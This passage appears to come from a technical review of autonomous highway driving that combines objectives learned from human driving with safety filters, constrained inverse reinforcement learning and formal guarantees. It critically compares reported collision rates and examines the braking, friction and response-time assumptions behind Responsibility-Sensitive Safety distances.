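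The filter checks safety over a limited time but does not prove it, although Phan-Minh and colleagues describe it as a kind of recursive safety guarantee. Their plans last six seconds, long enough for a car at 36 km/h to stop under the filter's assumptions. A car at 108 km/h would need more than 13 seconds. If the check ended with the plan, two cars at that speed could pass it with a gap of 40 metres, but a check that ran until both had stopped would require 94 metres. On a highway, the filter would need a longer horizon or a safe final state.

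The team tested the planner on 3,000 recorded ten-second scenes, in which the other road users repeated their recorded motion. The human driver scored 1.000 for progress and 0.984 for comfort, each out of a maximum of 1.

| Planner | Collision rate | Tailgating rate | Progress | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned score with filter | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.971 | 0.815 |
| Learned score alone | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.986 | 0.830 |
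| Standard car-following formula | 0.5% | 1.9% | 0.987 | 0.898 |
| Constant speed | 16.1% | 16.6% | 0.902 | 0.992 |

The filter reduced collisions by about two-thirds, but the rate was already low without it. The learned score alone avoided most collisions, largely through one feature, the time to collision. In a separate test on 1,000 scenes, removing that feature from the network's inputs raised the collision rate from 0.1% to 5.5%.

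On the Las Vegas Strip, the car without the filter drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles, and the safety driver took over twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the driver took over only in places where the test rules required it. This is encouraging but only weak evidence that the filter helped, because a car that averages two takeovers for undesired behaviour every 8.8 miles has about a one in five chance of needing none in 6.9 miles.

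### TreeIRL

Three years later, Tomov and colleagues at Motional reported that most of the candidates from DriveIRL's generator speed up or slow down too much for the situation, and that the filter may reject them all. Their planner, TreeIRL, keeps the learned score but replaces the generator with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions and focuses mainly on the promising ones.

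Every half second of simulated time, the search picks one of five values of jerk, from −2 to 2 m/s³. It runs 400 simulations that look eight seconds ahead, then passes 100 trajectories to a scorer trained on 1,360 hours of human driving. The search handles traffic ahead, and the scorer picks the most human-like of those trajectories.

TreeIRL has no separate filter. Its search penalizes a collision by ten times the square of the difference in speed, but weighs this penalty against those for slow or uncomfortable driving, so avoiding collisions is only a soft constraint. If every sequence the search finds ends in a collision, the scorer still picks one of them. The search also uses a single forecast for each of the other vehicles, which assumes that they never react to the ego car. Like DriveIRL, TreeIRL only follows its lane.

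The team compared the two planners, a version of DriveIRL with a filter, and the tree search without a learned score. The table combines 134 simulated cut-ins, chosen because they were hard, with tests on public roads in Las Vegas.

| | DriveIRL | DriveIRL with filter | Tree search alone | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins with a collision | 34% | 16% | 31% | 19% |
| Progress in cut-ins | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
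| Comfort in cut-ins | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Miles driven on the road | 64.3 | 87.9 | 115.8 | 268.4 |
| Miles per safety takeover | 1.4 | 6.8 | 7.7 | 17.9 |
| Miles per report of slow driving | 5.9 | 2.8 | over 115.8 | 134.2 |
| Miles per report of jerky driving | 6.4 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 13.4 |

In the simulated cut-ins, the filter and the tree search with a learned score prevented about the same number of collisions, with a difference of 3 points, or about four cut-ins. On the road, TreeIRL needed safety takeovers about one-twelfth as often as DriveIRL. Tomov and colleagues describe TreeIRL as close to two orders of magnitude safer, which is true only of failures to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead. DriveIRL had one of those every 2.6 miles and TreeIRL had none.

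A takeover also reflects the safety driver's judgment, not a crash, and many takeovers proved unnecessary when the team simulated them again. Still, TreeIRL had 15 takeovers in 268 miles of lane following, so its collision cost cannot replace a guarantee.

### Highway tests with hand-designed rewards

Nearly all the evidence on constraining a learned driving policy on highways comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which researchers write the reward by hand. This evidence is still relevant to learned rewards because the safety checks don't depend on how the policy was trained. However, they may have to intervene more or less often when the policy was learned from human driving.

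An early design of this type, by Mirchevska, Pek and colleagues (2018), combined a learned lane-change policy with formal verification. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026), the software tests actions in order of estimated value and carries out the first that keeps a safe distance. The guarantee is that the car never takes an action that fails the test. The car is guaranteed not to crash only if the other cars behave as the test assumes and some action always passes.

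Yan and colleagues compared this method with several others in CARLA, a driving simulator. One of these uses a Lagrangian penalty, which training adjusts until average violations fall below a limit. Another uses fallback switching, with a standard car-following formula taking control when the policy proposes something unsafe. The table gives the share of drives without a collision. In the column with cut-ins, cars in the next lane sometimes cut in at close range. The last column gives the share of drives in which the car left the highway at its exit.

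| Method | Two lanes | Two lanes with cut-ins | Exit | Exit reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | 8.6% | 5.0% | 62.1% | 0.0% |
| Lagrangian penalty | 96.9% | 37.9% | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| Takeover by a formula | 89.1% | 78.1% | 97.8% | 0.1% |
| Action checks | 100% | 38.0% | 99.7% | 42.3% |
| Action checks with extra rules | 100% | 87.5% | 99.4% | 50.2% |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 100% | 92.9% | 100% | 80.2% |

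Action checks prevented every collision in ordinary two-lane traffic but failed in most drives with cut-ins. The extra rules help a lot. A check depends on correctly identifying which cars are in the way, and one of the rules counts a car near the lane marking as being in both lanes, so the check probably detects a cut-in sooner.

Yan and colleagues' own method trains eleven networks, each for a different set of permitted actions. If the check rejects an action, a network trained without that action proposes the next one. The method also uses a reward machine, a small set of states and transitions that determines which reward applies. Here it rewards the car for speed while all the relevant gaps are safe and gives no reward otherwise, but it does not forbid any actions. In the team's tests, the checks provided most of the safety, while the reward machine accounted for most of the efficiency.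 Removing the checked networks but keeping the reward machine reduced the share of drives with cut-ins that were collision-free from 92.9% to 38.8%. Removing only the reward machine reduced it to 87.1% but cut the average reward by more than half.

Crashes occurred in 7.1% of the two-lane drives with cut-ins and 13.4% of those on a road with more lanes, although Yan and colleagues conclude that their method keeps driving free of collisions in both training and deployment. A gap in the table of permitted actions may contribute. If the ego car is too close to the vehicles in front and behind and cannot change lanes safely, the table only permits it to hold its speed. Yan and colleagues treat this action as safe by construction, but it does not restore the gap ahead, and the RSS rules would require the car to brake.

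These tests resemble highway driving mainly in their road layout. The ego car never exceeds 36 km/h and receives exact positions from the simulator. Some results are also erratic. With formula-based takeover, 48.2% of ordinary merges were collision-free, compared with 85.3% of merges with cut-ins, which should be harder.

The word "guarantee" has an even weaker meaning in *LA-RL* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which combines a learned policy with constrained optimisation. The team trains a small language model to choose between keeping the lane and moving left or right. A model predictive controller then plans the motion for the next two seconds. Its hand-set cost function penalises effort, abrupt control and deviation from a reference. Such a controller could instead minimise a cost learned through IRL.

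The constraint for the vehicle ahead uses the barrier

$$h=d-\alpha v-r,$$

where $d$ is the gap, $v$ the ego car's speed, and $\alpha$ and $r$ are constants. At each step of 0.2 seconds, the plan must satisfy

$$h(x_{k+1})\ \ge\ (1-\kappa)\,h(x_k)-\epsilon .$$

With $\kappa=0.8$, the car may use up four-fifths of its margin in one step. The constraint is also soft, because the slack $\epsilon$ lets the plan violate even this condition in exchange for a penalty in the cost function. The barrier does not include the leader's speed. The planning horizon is shorter than the time a fast car needs to stop, and no terminal set compensates for this.

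Shu and colleagues tested the system in highway-env on three lanes, with 100 one-minute drives at each traffic density. A drive failed if the car crashed or the controller found no solution. Despite the safety guarantees promised in the paper's full title, some drives failed. The success rate was 100% in light traffic, 98% in medium traffic and 84% in dense traffic.

The slack may nevertheless have made the car safer. Two earlier planners without it succeeded in about 30% of drives in light traffic and at most 2% in dense traffic. Shu and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the planners slowing too late or having no solution to their optimisation problem. Those planners also chose lanes differently, so the slack may not account for the whole difference. In a separate test of LA-RL on four and five lanes, reducing the slack lowered success from 97.5% to 90% in the easiest setting and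 from 80% to 77.5% in the hardest. A hard constraint is useful only if the designers have also decided what the car does when it can't satisfy that constraint.

### How large a table of permitted actions becomes

Instead of checking each action on the road, engineers can work out the permitted actions in advance and store them. Rieder and colleagues do this for highway-env with a simplified model that has a finite number of states. The risk of an action is the probability of a later violation, provided that the car always takes the safest action afterwards:

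$$\text{risk}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\min_{a'}\text{risk}(s',a').$$

Here $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and the risk is 1 once a violation has happened. For the highway, they set the accepted risk to zero and the horizon to infinity, so the shield permits an action only if the car can stay safe forever in the model. For instance, when the ego car is beside another car, the shield removes the lane change towards it.

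The table below gives the size of this lookup table and the number of nodes in a decision tree that stores the same information.

| Road | Speed | Size of lookup table | Nodes in decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | Fixed | 358 | 7 |
| Two lanes | Variable | 3,553 | 113 |
| Three lanes | Fixed | 8,355 | 18 |
| Three lanes | Variable | 232,216 | 555 |

Letting the ego car change its speed makes the table about 10 times larger on two lanes and 28 times larger on three. Adding a third lane makes it 23 times larger if the car's speed is fixed and 65 times larger if it can change. A laptop calculated the largest table in 50 seconds. But if a fourth lane multiplied its size by 65 again, it would have 15 million entries, even with speeds limited to between 20 and 29 m/s. A formula such as the RSS distance avoids this growth because the car evaluates it separately for each nearby vehicle.

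The decision trees are small enough to inspect, which helps an engineer find mistakes in the model. The guarantee covers only that model, in which "safe" means at least 20 metres from other cars. At highway speeds, 20 metres leaves less than a second to respond, as does the similar distance learned from highD.

### Do filters make cars timid or jerky?

A filter can make a car drive too slowly by removing the candidate trajectories that make progress. It can also make the ride jerky, because a candidate may pass at one moment and fail at the next, so the car goes straight from accelerating to braking. Both effects appeared in the DriveIRL tests. They were small in 2022, when progress and comfort each fell by about 0.015 with the filter. In the 2025 road tests, the team on board reported slow driving about twice as often with the filter as without it, and jerky driving about three times as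 often.

Results were similar in simulations of the complete driving software, where the share of drives in which another car hit the ego car from behind rose from 16% to 28% with the filter. The cars behind repeated recorded motion and couldn't brake in response, so Tomov and colleagues interpret these collisions as a sign that the ego car drove slowly. Road measurements were less consistent. With the filter, sudden taps on the brake were less than half as frequent, but harsh braking was about equally frequent. One reason may be that the safety driver took over 45 times in 64 miles without the filter, and takeovers often involve sudden braking.

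Tomov and colleagues blame the list of candidate trajectories as much as the filter for the uncomfortable driving. Once the filter has removed the unsafe candidates, the rest may be too few and too similar to include a smooth response. TreeIRL, which has a better list, was about as safe as the filtered planner in simulated cut-ins and much more comfortable. This result doesn't settle how much the list is to blame, because TreeIRL has no hard filter. An experiment that applies DriveIRL's filter to the candidates from TreeIRL's search is still needed.

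The choice of replacement also matters. Prebet and colleagues found that their shield reduced reward less than a monitor that always braked. With a car-following formula as the fallback, 97.8% of the drives in Yan and colleagues' exit test were free of collisions, but the car reached its exit in only one drive in a thousand. This is probably mostly because the formula cannot change lanes.

Learned policies can also be overly cautious without a filter. In Shu and colleagues' comparison, one unfiltered policy completed 94% of its drives in light traffic by following whatever was in front of it, changing lanes about once every 17 drives. In dense traffic, where caution was not enough, it completed 2%. Both its caution and its failure in dense traffic came from training.

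## Building constraints into the learning of the objective

An objective learned without constraints may no longer reproduce human driving once a filter restricts the car. The filter removes some of the options the objective ranks and changes which situations the car encounters. Several groups therefore apply the constraints during learning as well as on the road.

### How a filter distorts a fitted objective

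Suppose drivers behind trucks can either pull out or stay. In half of the scenes, the gap in the next lane is too short and nobody pulls out. In the other half, drivers pull out 80% of the time, so they pull out in 40% of all scenes.

Without the constraint, a maximum-entropy model whose only feature is whether the car pulls out treats both actions as available in every scene. It can then match the overall rate of 40% only with a reward of ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41, for pulling out, as if the drivers slightly disliked overtaking. With the constraint, only the scenes with a safe gap affect the fit, and the reward is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The table shows what happens when a filter then stops the car from pulling out into any unsafe gap.

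| | Reward for pulling out | Pulls out if the gap is safe | Pulls out overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drivers | – | 80% | 40% |
| Fitted without the constraint, then filtered | −0.41 | 40% | 20% |
| Fitted with the constraint, then filtered | 1.39 | 80% | 40% |

If each scene is independent of the last, a driver needs 2.5 scenes on average to get past a truck, and the car with the distorted objective needs five, so it spends twice as long behind trucks. A planner that always picks the best option would never overtake.

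A second feature for short gaps would fix the problem in this example, because its weight could account for the drivers' refusal. But the objective would then need a suitable feature for every constraint, including the safe distance, which depends on two speeds and a gap at once.

Even a correct objective can lead to poor driving if the policy learns to maximise it without the constraints. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a small example in which a policy can reach endings worth 3, 2 or 1 points. The routes to 3 and 1 begin the same way, but the route to 3 then passes through an unsafe state. A policy trained without the constraint starts along this shared route to reach the 3, and when a safety filter blocks the unsafe step, it can only reach the 1. A policy trained with the constraint heads for the 2 from the start.

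The car might move left to pass a column of trucks shortly before its exit, planning to cut back in through a gap that is too short. The filter blocks the cut-in, so the car misses its exit. It would have done better to stay behind the trucks.

Kalweit and colleagues' remedy changes how the policy estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of an action. Training moves each estimate towards

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'\in A(s')}Q(s',a'),$$

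where $s'$ is the next state and $A(s')$ contains only the actions that are safe there. Ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum over all actions, so it credits the car with future rewards that the filter will never let it collect. The restriction also speeds up learning, because the algorithm no longer explores the value of forbidden routes. In larger versions of the example, it needed 25% fewer samples with one tempting unsafe route and up to 90% fewer with ten.

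The same team carried the idea over to IRL. Kalweit, Werling and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, assume that a driver chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. For two actions $a$ and $b$, the rewards then satisfy

$$r(s,a)-r(s,b)=\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}-\gamma\,(V_a-V_b),$$

where $\pi$ gives the driver's action probabilities and $V_a$ and $V_b$ are the values of the best continuation after each action. If the driver picks both actions equally often but $a$ leads to a better position, $a$ must have the lower immediate reward. When every drive has an end, the algorithm can work backwards from it and compute the rewards directly, without solving the whole decision problem again after each update.

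Their method learns this reward from drivers who were free to take any action, then uses the restricted maximum to train a policy that obeys constraints the drivers did not have. In the SUMO traffic simulator, the method learned to change lanes competently from data equivalent to 30 minutes of demonstrations.

Whether to apply the constraints while fitting the reward depends on whether the drivers obeyed them. Maierhofer and colleagues' test of the safe-distance rule showed that some drivers in highD obeyed it and others did not. If the model assumes that all drivers obey the constraints, it assigns violations zero probability, so no choice of weights can explain the drivers who committed them. Fitting the reward without the constraints avoids this problem but attributes the obedient drivers' caution to preference.

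### Maximum-entropy IRL with a restricted set of actions

Fischer, Eyberg and colleagues, in *Sampling-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Safety Constraints*, study drivers who do obey the constraints. The team, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and BMW, starts from a soft policy, which prefers better actions but sometimes takes worse ones, and restricts it to the safe set:

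$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'\in A(s)}e^{Q(s,a')/\alpha}}\quad\text{for } a\in A(s),$$

with probability zero for every other action. The number $\alpha$ sets how random the policy is. The training target changes too. In place of the maximum over safe actions, it uses

$$\alpha\ln\sum_{a'\in A(s')}e^{Q(s',a')/\alpha},$$

which is close to the maximum when $\alpha$ is small. Unsafe actions contribute nothing to either sum, exactly as if each had a reward of minus infinity.

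The new target also raises the value of a state that offers several safe actions. If three are equally good, the state is worth $\alpha\ln 3$ more than if only one were available. With $\alpha$ at 0.1 the bonus is 0.11, eleven times the penalty for a lane change in the team's first test. The more random policy changed lanes less, which Fischer and colleagues had not expected. The car tended to follow another vehicle in the centre lane, where it can usually change lanes safely to either side, whereas a car that is passing others has fewer safe actions. For values of $\alpha$ up to 1, the reward was no lower than with constrained Q-learning.

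For the IRL tests, Fischer and colleagues simulated a circular three-lane highway one kilometre long in SUMO. At each step the ego car keeps its lane or moves left or right. A rule-based module checks lane changes, and they give the method of Pek, Zahn and Althoff, which uses formalised traffic rules, as an example. A separate controller handles speed and following distance. They assume that this controller always makes keeping the lane safe, so the set $A(s)$ is never empty.

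The expert is also simulated. Its reward is its speed as a share of the 24 m/s limit, minus 1 for each lane change. The team knows this reward, so it can check whether a method recovers the right behaviour. The methods received 20,000 demonstrations of five steps each.

They differ in how they handle the sum over all possible trajectories in the maximum-entropy likelihood. Guided cost learning, an established method, samples trajectories from a policy and gives each the weight

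$$w(\zeta)=\frac{e^{r(\zeta)}}{\pi(\zeta)},$$

where $r(\zeta)$ is the trajectory's total reward and $\pi(\zeta)$ the probability that the policy takes it. This is importance sampling, which corrects for the policy choosing some trajectories more often than others. Relative-entropy IRL uses a variant that compares trajectories with those of a baseline policy. Fischer and colleagues propose dropping the weights and simply averaging over trajectories from the constrained soft policy, which they retrain after every update of the reward.

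| | Mean speed | Steps with a lane change | Difference in lane changes from the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 15.29 m/s | 5.7% | – |
| No weights | 15.34 m/s | 5.9% | +3.1% |
| Relative-entropy IRL | 15.52 m/s | 11.0% | +93% |
| Guided cost learning | 14.70 m/s | 4.0% | −30% |

The weights go wrong, for example, when the samples include both light traffic and a traffic jam. In light traffic, all three actions may be safe for five steps, which gives 243 possible trajectories. If the policy chooses among them evenly, each has a probability of 1/243. In the jam, keeping the lane may be the only safe action, so the only possible trajectory has a probability of 1. If the car drives at the speed limit in light traffic and at half of it in the jam, and lane changes carry no penalty, the total rewards are 5 and 2.5. Each trajectory in light traffic then has $243\times e^{2.5}$, or about 3,000,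 times the weight of the one in the jam, so light traffic almost entirely determines the average over the samples.

Fischer and colleagues measured the effect by giving each method the true reward and samples from the expert. A sound method would leave the reward unchanged. The unweighted averages were a speed of 0.72 of the limit and lane changes in 6.9% of steps, but guided cost learning's weights raised these to 0.89 and 18%. To bring the weighted averages down to the demonstrated ones, the method has to lower the reward for both speed and lane changes, and the resulting car drives slower than the expert and changes lanes less.

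The team attributes the bias to combining importance sampling with constraints, but did not run the highway experiments without constraints for comparison. In the example above, normalising the weights separately for each starting scene would remove the problem, so part of the cause may be that the method pools light and dense traffic. The team also cites earlier robotics work in which results improved when researchers dropped the weights.

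No car in these tests violated a constraint, because every policy could choose only from $A(s)$. A biased reward changed the car's driving style but could not make it take an action that the module had rejected. The mean speed of about 55 km/h suggests that the expert spent much of its time in dense traffic, so the tests provide less evidence about fast, open roads.

The team also tried more flexible forms of the reward. A network with one hidden layer gave a policy closer to the expert's than the correct two-term formula did, but one with two hidden layers did worse. They suggest that extra parameters may help the reward capture long-term consequences.

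### Safety as part of the learned reward

Safety can also be built into adversarial IRL, which trains a classifier to tell human driving from the policy's. In *Safety-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Highway Autonomous Driving*, Li, Wagner and Wang (2021) argue that IRL is even more vulnerable to unsafe situations than ordinary reinforcement learning, since it can infer the importance of safety only from the demonstrations. Their algorithm, S-AIRL, adds information about safety in three steps.

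The method begins with a safety critic, a network that estimates how likely the car is to remain safe after taking a given action in a given state. A control barrier function, which limits how quickly the car may approach the edge of a safe set, guides the critic's training. The barrier function brings in knowledge of how cars move and removes the need to train a separate policy to guide exploration. The critic's estimate then goes into the classifier, which can use risk to distinguish the policy's driving from human driving. Finally, a term called a regulator penalises the classifier during training if the reward derived from it is high for risky actions.

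The regulator addresses a weakness of learning from recordings. If drivers sometimes follow closely and never crash, the classifier can learn to reward close following. The regulator lowers that reward regardless of what the drivers did. The learned reward therefore combines an estimate of what the drivers wanted with a requirement from the engineers.

Li and colleagues tested S-AIRL on a simulated highway and report 32.6% fewer collisions than with plain adversarial IRL, at the same level of imitation. The project page, *safe adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (S-AIRL)*, rounds the figure to 30% and lists the simulator as highway-env, where the other cars follow standard formulas.

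This is an improvement, but two-thirds of the collisions remain. For instance, if plain adversarial IRL crashed on 10% of drives, S-AIRL would crash on 6.7%, and a car making 20 such drives would have about a 75% chance of at least one crash. A control barrier function can support a proof of safety when it limits every action on the road. In S-AIRL it only helps to train the critic, whose estimates can be wrong, and the regulator is a soft constraint that other training terms can outweigh. S-AIRL could still be useful with a filter, because a policy that takes fewer risks should need fewer interventions.

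### A safety layer inside the policy

*Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) puts a hard constraint inside the policy and trains the two together. The method, FAGIL, builds on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy against a classifier.

FAGIL considers an action safe if the car would still have some manoeuvre afterwards that avoids a collision whatever the other vehicles do. Let $d(s)$ be positive in a collision and otherwise zero or negative, such as minus the distance to the nearest vehicle or road edge. The safety cost of an action is

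$$w(s,a)=\min_{\text{ego plans}}\ \max_{\text{others}}\ \max_{t}\ d(s_t),$$

the worst value of $d$ that the car would reach if it then followed its best plan. The action is safe if $w\le 0$. To keep the calculation manageable, the method considers only a few ego plans, such as emergency braking and swerving, and computes the rectangles that other cars could reach under limits on speed and acceleration.

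An action here is a pair of accelerations, forward and sideways, so there are infinitely many to check. Geiger and Straehle divide the possible pairs into boxes and test the centre of each. Suppose the centre leaves 3 metres of clearance, and changing the acceleration by 1 m/s² changes the clearance by at most 2 metres. Every action within 1.5 m/s² of the centre is then safe, and the whole box passes if it fits within that range.

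They prove a general bound of $L\max\{1,\beta^T\}$ on this rate of change over a horizon of $T$ steps, where $d$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of state and each time step multiplies the difference between two states by at most $\beta$. With $\beta=1.1$ and 40 steps, the bound is about 45 times $L$, so a given clearance guarantees the safety of a far smaller range of actions. A longer horizon therefore makes the check more cautious or requires many more boxes.

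FAGIL also has a version that tests the corners of each box instead of the centre. Its proof requires linear motion and a convex safety cost, so that the cost inside a box never exceeds its highest value at a corner. Geiger and Straehle acknowledge that their highway experiment does not strictly meet these conditions, so only the version that tests centres has a rigorous guarantee there.

Next, a safety layer maps each action the policy proposes into a safe box. It leaves actions that are already in a safe box unchanged and moves the others to the corresponding point of the nearest safe box. For example, suppose the boxes cover only forward acceleration and are 2 m/s² wide, with 0 to 2 m/s² unsafe and −2 to 0 m/s² safe. The layer then subtracts 2 from each unsafe proposal, so 1.5 becomes −0.5.

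Training requires the probability density of the action the car takes, which the layer makes easy to compute. The density at −0.5 is the policy's original density there plus its density at 1.5. When boxes differ in size, a scaling factor corrects each term. If the layer instead moved every unsafe proposal to the nearest safe value, that value would have a nonzero probability, and the policy would no longer have a density.

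The disadvantage is that the resulting acceleration jumps at the edge of a box. A proposal of −0.01 m/s² stays unchanged, but 0.01 m/s² becomes −1.99 m/s², so a tiny change in the network's output can make the car brake noticeably. Geiger and Straehle mention that such discontinuities may complicate training.

As in fail-safe planning, the car stores its last verified fallback and carries it out if no box passes. Geiger and Straehle guarantee that the car stays safe up to the horizon $T$ if at least one safe action exists at the start. They note that a condition on the final state would extend this guarantee to an infinite horizon.

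### The cost of adding the layer only at test time

Training an imitator without the safety layer and adding the layer afterwards takes much less computation than training with it. Geiger and Straehle compare the two approaches mathematically. They assume that the demonstrator is always safe and that training brings the imitator's distribution of states and actions to within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's. If training includes the layer, the imitator's total cost over $T$ steps differs from the demonstrator's by at most $2\varepsilon T$ times the highest cost of a single step. If engineers add the layer only at test time, the difference can grow with $\varepsilon T^2$ until the car performs badly at almost every step.

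The proof uses a driver who follows another car at a constant distance. The imitator usually does the same, but occasionally it speeds up, comes too close and drops back. A safety layer added after training prevents it from coming too close, and the only safe action left is to move onto the shoulder. The imitator never went there in training, so it has not learned to return and stays there permanently.

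Suppose the imitator speeds up on one step in a thousand. Without the layer, it spends about 3 steps in 1,000 away from the driver's state. With the layer added at test time, each intervention is safe, but the car stops imitating the driver. On average, it spends about 5 of the first 100 steps and 368 of the first 1,000 away from the driver's state.

The quadratic growth is a worst case in a constructed environment. The comparison also assumes that training with the layer reaches the same accuracy $\varepsilon$, but the layer can make training harder.

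The difference is much smaller in the test on real data. Geiger and Straehle used about 1,500 trajectories from a straight section of highD and replaced one car at a time, while all others repeated their recorded motion. The table gives the results for their more flexible type of policy, with errors measured as distances from the real driver's position over four seconds.

| Method | Mean error | Error after 4 s | Crashed or left the road |
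|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL without a layer | 0.44 m | 1.22 m | 11% |
| GAIL with a penalty for collisions | 0.53 m | 1.50 m | 11% |
| Layer added at test time | 0.59 m | 1.72 m | 0% |
| FAGIL, centres tested | 0.57 m | 1.68 m | 0% |
| FAGIL, corners tested | 0.58 m | 1.69 m | 0% |

The layer removed all the crashes but added almost half a metre to the final error. Training with the layer reduced that increase by only 4 centimetres. The experiment was unlikely to reveal quadratic growth because errors had only four seconds to accumulate. The collision penalty did not reduce crashes, and with a simpler policy, crashes were more frequent with the penalty (22%) than without it (13%). Geiger and Straehle suggest that the small dataset may be partly responsible.

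The zero crash rate covers a limited set of dangers. The team removed initial states that were already unsafe, and removed other vehicles from the simulation as soon as they were behind the ego car. This is common practice because a driver is usually not to blame for being hit from behind. But it means that the check doesn't account for a faster car approaching from behind in the next lane. It would let the ego car pull out from behind the truck into the path of the car that is 60 metres back at 120 km/h, which the formalised overtaking rule forbids.

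Computation time is another obstacle. One safe set took about 1.5 seconds to compute on a standard processor, and a car at 30 m/s travels 45 metres in that time. Geiger and Straehle expect parallel code to be substantially faster.

FAGIL learns a policy, and its reward remains implicit in the classifier, so engineers get no separate objective to read, adjust or hand to a planner with different constraints. If the constraints change, engineers would have to retrain the policy or accept the mismatch that the theorem describes.

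### The search for a method with all three parts

A search of arXiv for papers from 2025 onwards found no work on highway driving that combines an objective learned by IRL, written traffic rules and a proof of safety with no time limit. The search did not cover earlier years or other collections, so such work may exist.

Several projects come close to combining a learned objective with formal safety guarantees for highway driving. Fischer and colleagues learn an objective for highway driving and add a rule-based check, but they don't prove that the car can always stay safe. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Highway Merging with Safety Guarantees* (D'Alessandro, 2020) adds a safety filter to behaviour cloning, which doesn't infer an objective. *SHAIL* (Jamgochian, Buehrle and colleagues, 2022) applies safety-aware adversarial imitation to urban driving. Tomov and colleagues also work on city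 streets, and their planner handles collisions through a penalty. Prebet and colleagues prove safety with no time limit, but their networks did not learn from people.

For a single lane, Fischer and colleagues' method appears to be compatible with the theorem of Prebet and colleagues. The method needs at least one permitted action at all times, and the theorem provides one because braking is always permitted while the margin is positive. A soft policy restricted to permitted actions would be safe in the model for a drive of any length, whatever weights IRL found.

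Fitting those weights to real drivers would be harder. With the weakest brakes that Prebet and colleagues assumed, a driver who holds 30 m/s two seconds behind another car breaks the rule at every step, so the constrained model could not explain this driving. Researchers would have to discard such recordings, treat the drivers as unconstrained, or justify stronger guaranteed braking. To cover lane changes, they would also need a broader theorem.

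## What the guarantees assume about the car, the road and other drivers

A safety proof guarantees safety only if its assumptions hold. For two cars travelling at 30 m/s, the RSS formula gives a safe distance of 60 metres. This is enough if the ego car responds within 1 second, accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² during that time and then brakes at 6 m/s² or harder, and if the car in front never brakes harder than 8 m/s². A theorem prover can check that safety follows from these conditions, but not that a particular car on a particular road meets them. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind RSS, points out that ensuring future safety requires some assumptions about how other vehicles behave.

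### How far the safe distance moves

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* also cites a published set of parameters with guaranteed braking of only 4 m/s². This value raises the ego car's braking distance in the example from 85 to 128 metres, and the safe distance to about 103 metres (31 + 128 − 56). If a car keeps only 60 metres because its engineers assumed 6 m/s², but its worn brakes allow only 4 m/s², then in the worst case it hits the stopped leader at 67 km/h.

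The table changes the conditions of the example one at a time. Both cars start at 30 m/s.

| Change | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 60 m |
| Guaranteed braking of 4 m/s² | 103 m |
| Leader can brake at 10 m/s² | 71 m |
| Response time of 0.5 s | 39 m |
| Response time of 2 s | 104 m |
| Both cars on a 5% downhill slope | 64 m |
| Wet road that limits both cars to 4 m/s² | 47 m |
| Ego car reaches ice as it starts to brake and manages 1 m/s², leader on clear road | 487 m |

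The wet road shortens the required following distance because the formula depends on the difference between the two cars' stopping distances, and the wet road reduces the leader's braking by half but the ego car's by only a third. For a stationary obstacle, the ego car now needs 159 metres instead of 116.

Response time matters about as much as braking, and researchers disagree widely about what value to assume. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) tests versions of RSS with response times of 0.117, 0.75 and 1.924 seconds. In the example, these would give safe distances of 23, 50 and 101 metres.

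Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, calculated the RSS following distance for many combinations of braking ability, with both cars at 25 m/s and a response time of half a second. The distances range from 1.4 metres, for an ego car with excellent brakes behind a leader with very poor ones, to 727 metres, for an ego car on ice behind a leader whose braking has no upper limit. Weast worked at Intel, which owned Mobileye and paid for the research, but the result is still a problem for RSS because no single distance in that range is both safe on ice and usable on a dry road.

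They also describe a case in which no following distance would prevent a collision. The lead car slides down one side of an icy valley and partway up the other, then slides backwards into the ego car, which is also sliding down. The RSS rule for following another car assumes that the lead car never rolls back.

### Tyres, load and delay

Neither the single-lane theorem nor highway-env's bicycle model includes tyre forces. On a real road, the tyres supply braking and steering from the same grip, roughly within the limit

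$$\sqrt{a_{\text{brake}}^2+a_{\text{side}}^2}\ \le\ \mu g,$$

where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction and $g$ is 9.8 m/s². On a wet road with a limit of 5 m/s², a car at 30 m/s in a curve with a radius of 300 metres needs 3 m/s² just to follow the curve. That leaves 4 m/s² for braking. A planner that checked braking and steering separately could approve a fallback manoeuvre that brakes at 4 m/s² and swerves at 4 m/s², although the two together need 5.7.

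A slope slightly reduces the force that presses the car onto the road, and on a descent gravity also works against the brakes. Koopman and colleagues add that a banked curve can raise or lower the available grip, depending on which way the road tilts. They also list reasons why a car's braking may get worse, including overheated or wet brakes, worn tyres and faults in the brake actuator.

A heavy load reduces a car's maximum deceleration if the brakes reach their maximum force before the tyres lose grip. If the brakes can produce at most 12,000 newtons, a 1,500 kg car can slow at 8 m/s², but with another 500 kg of passengers and luggage it can slow at only 6 m/s².

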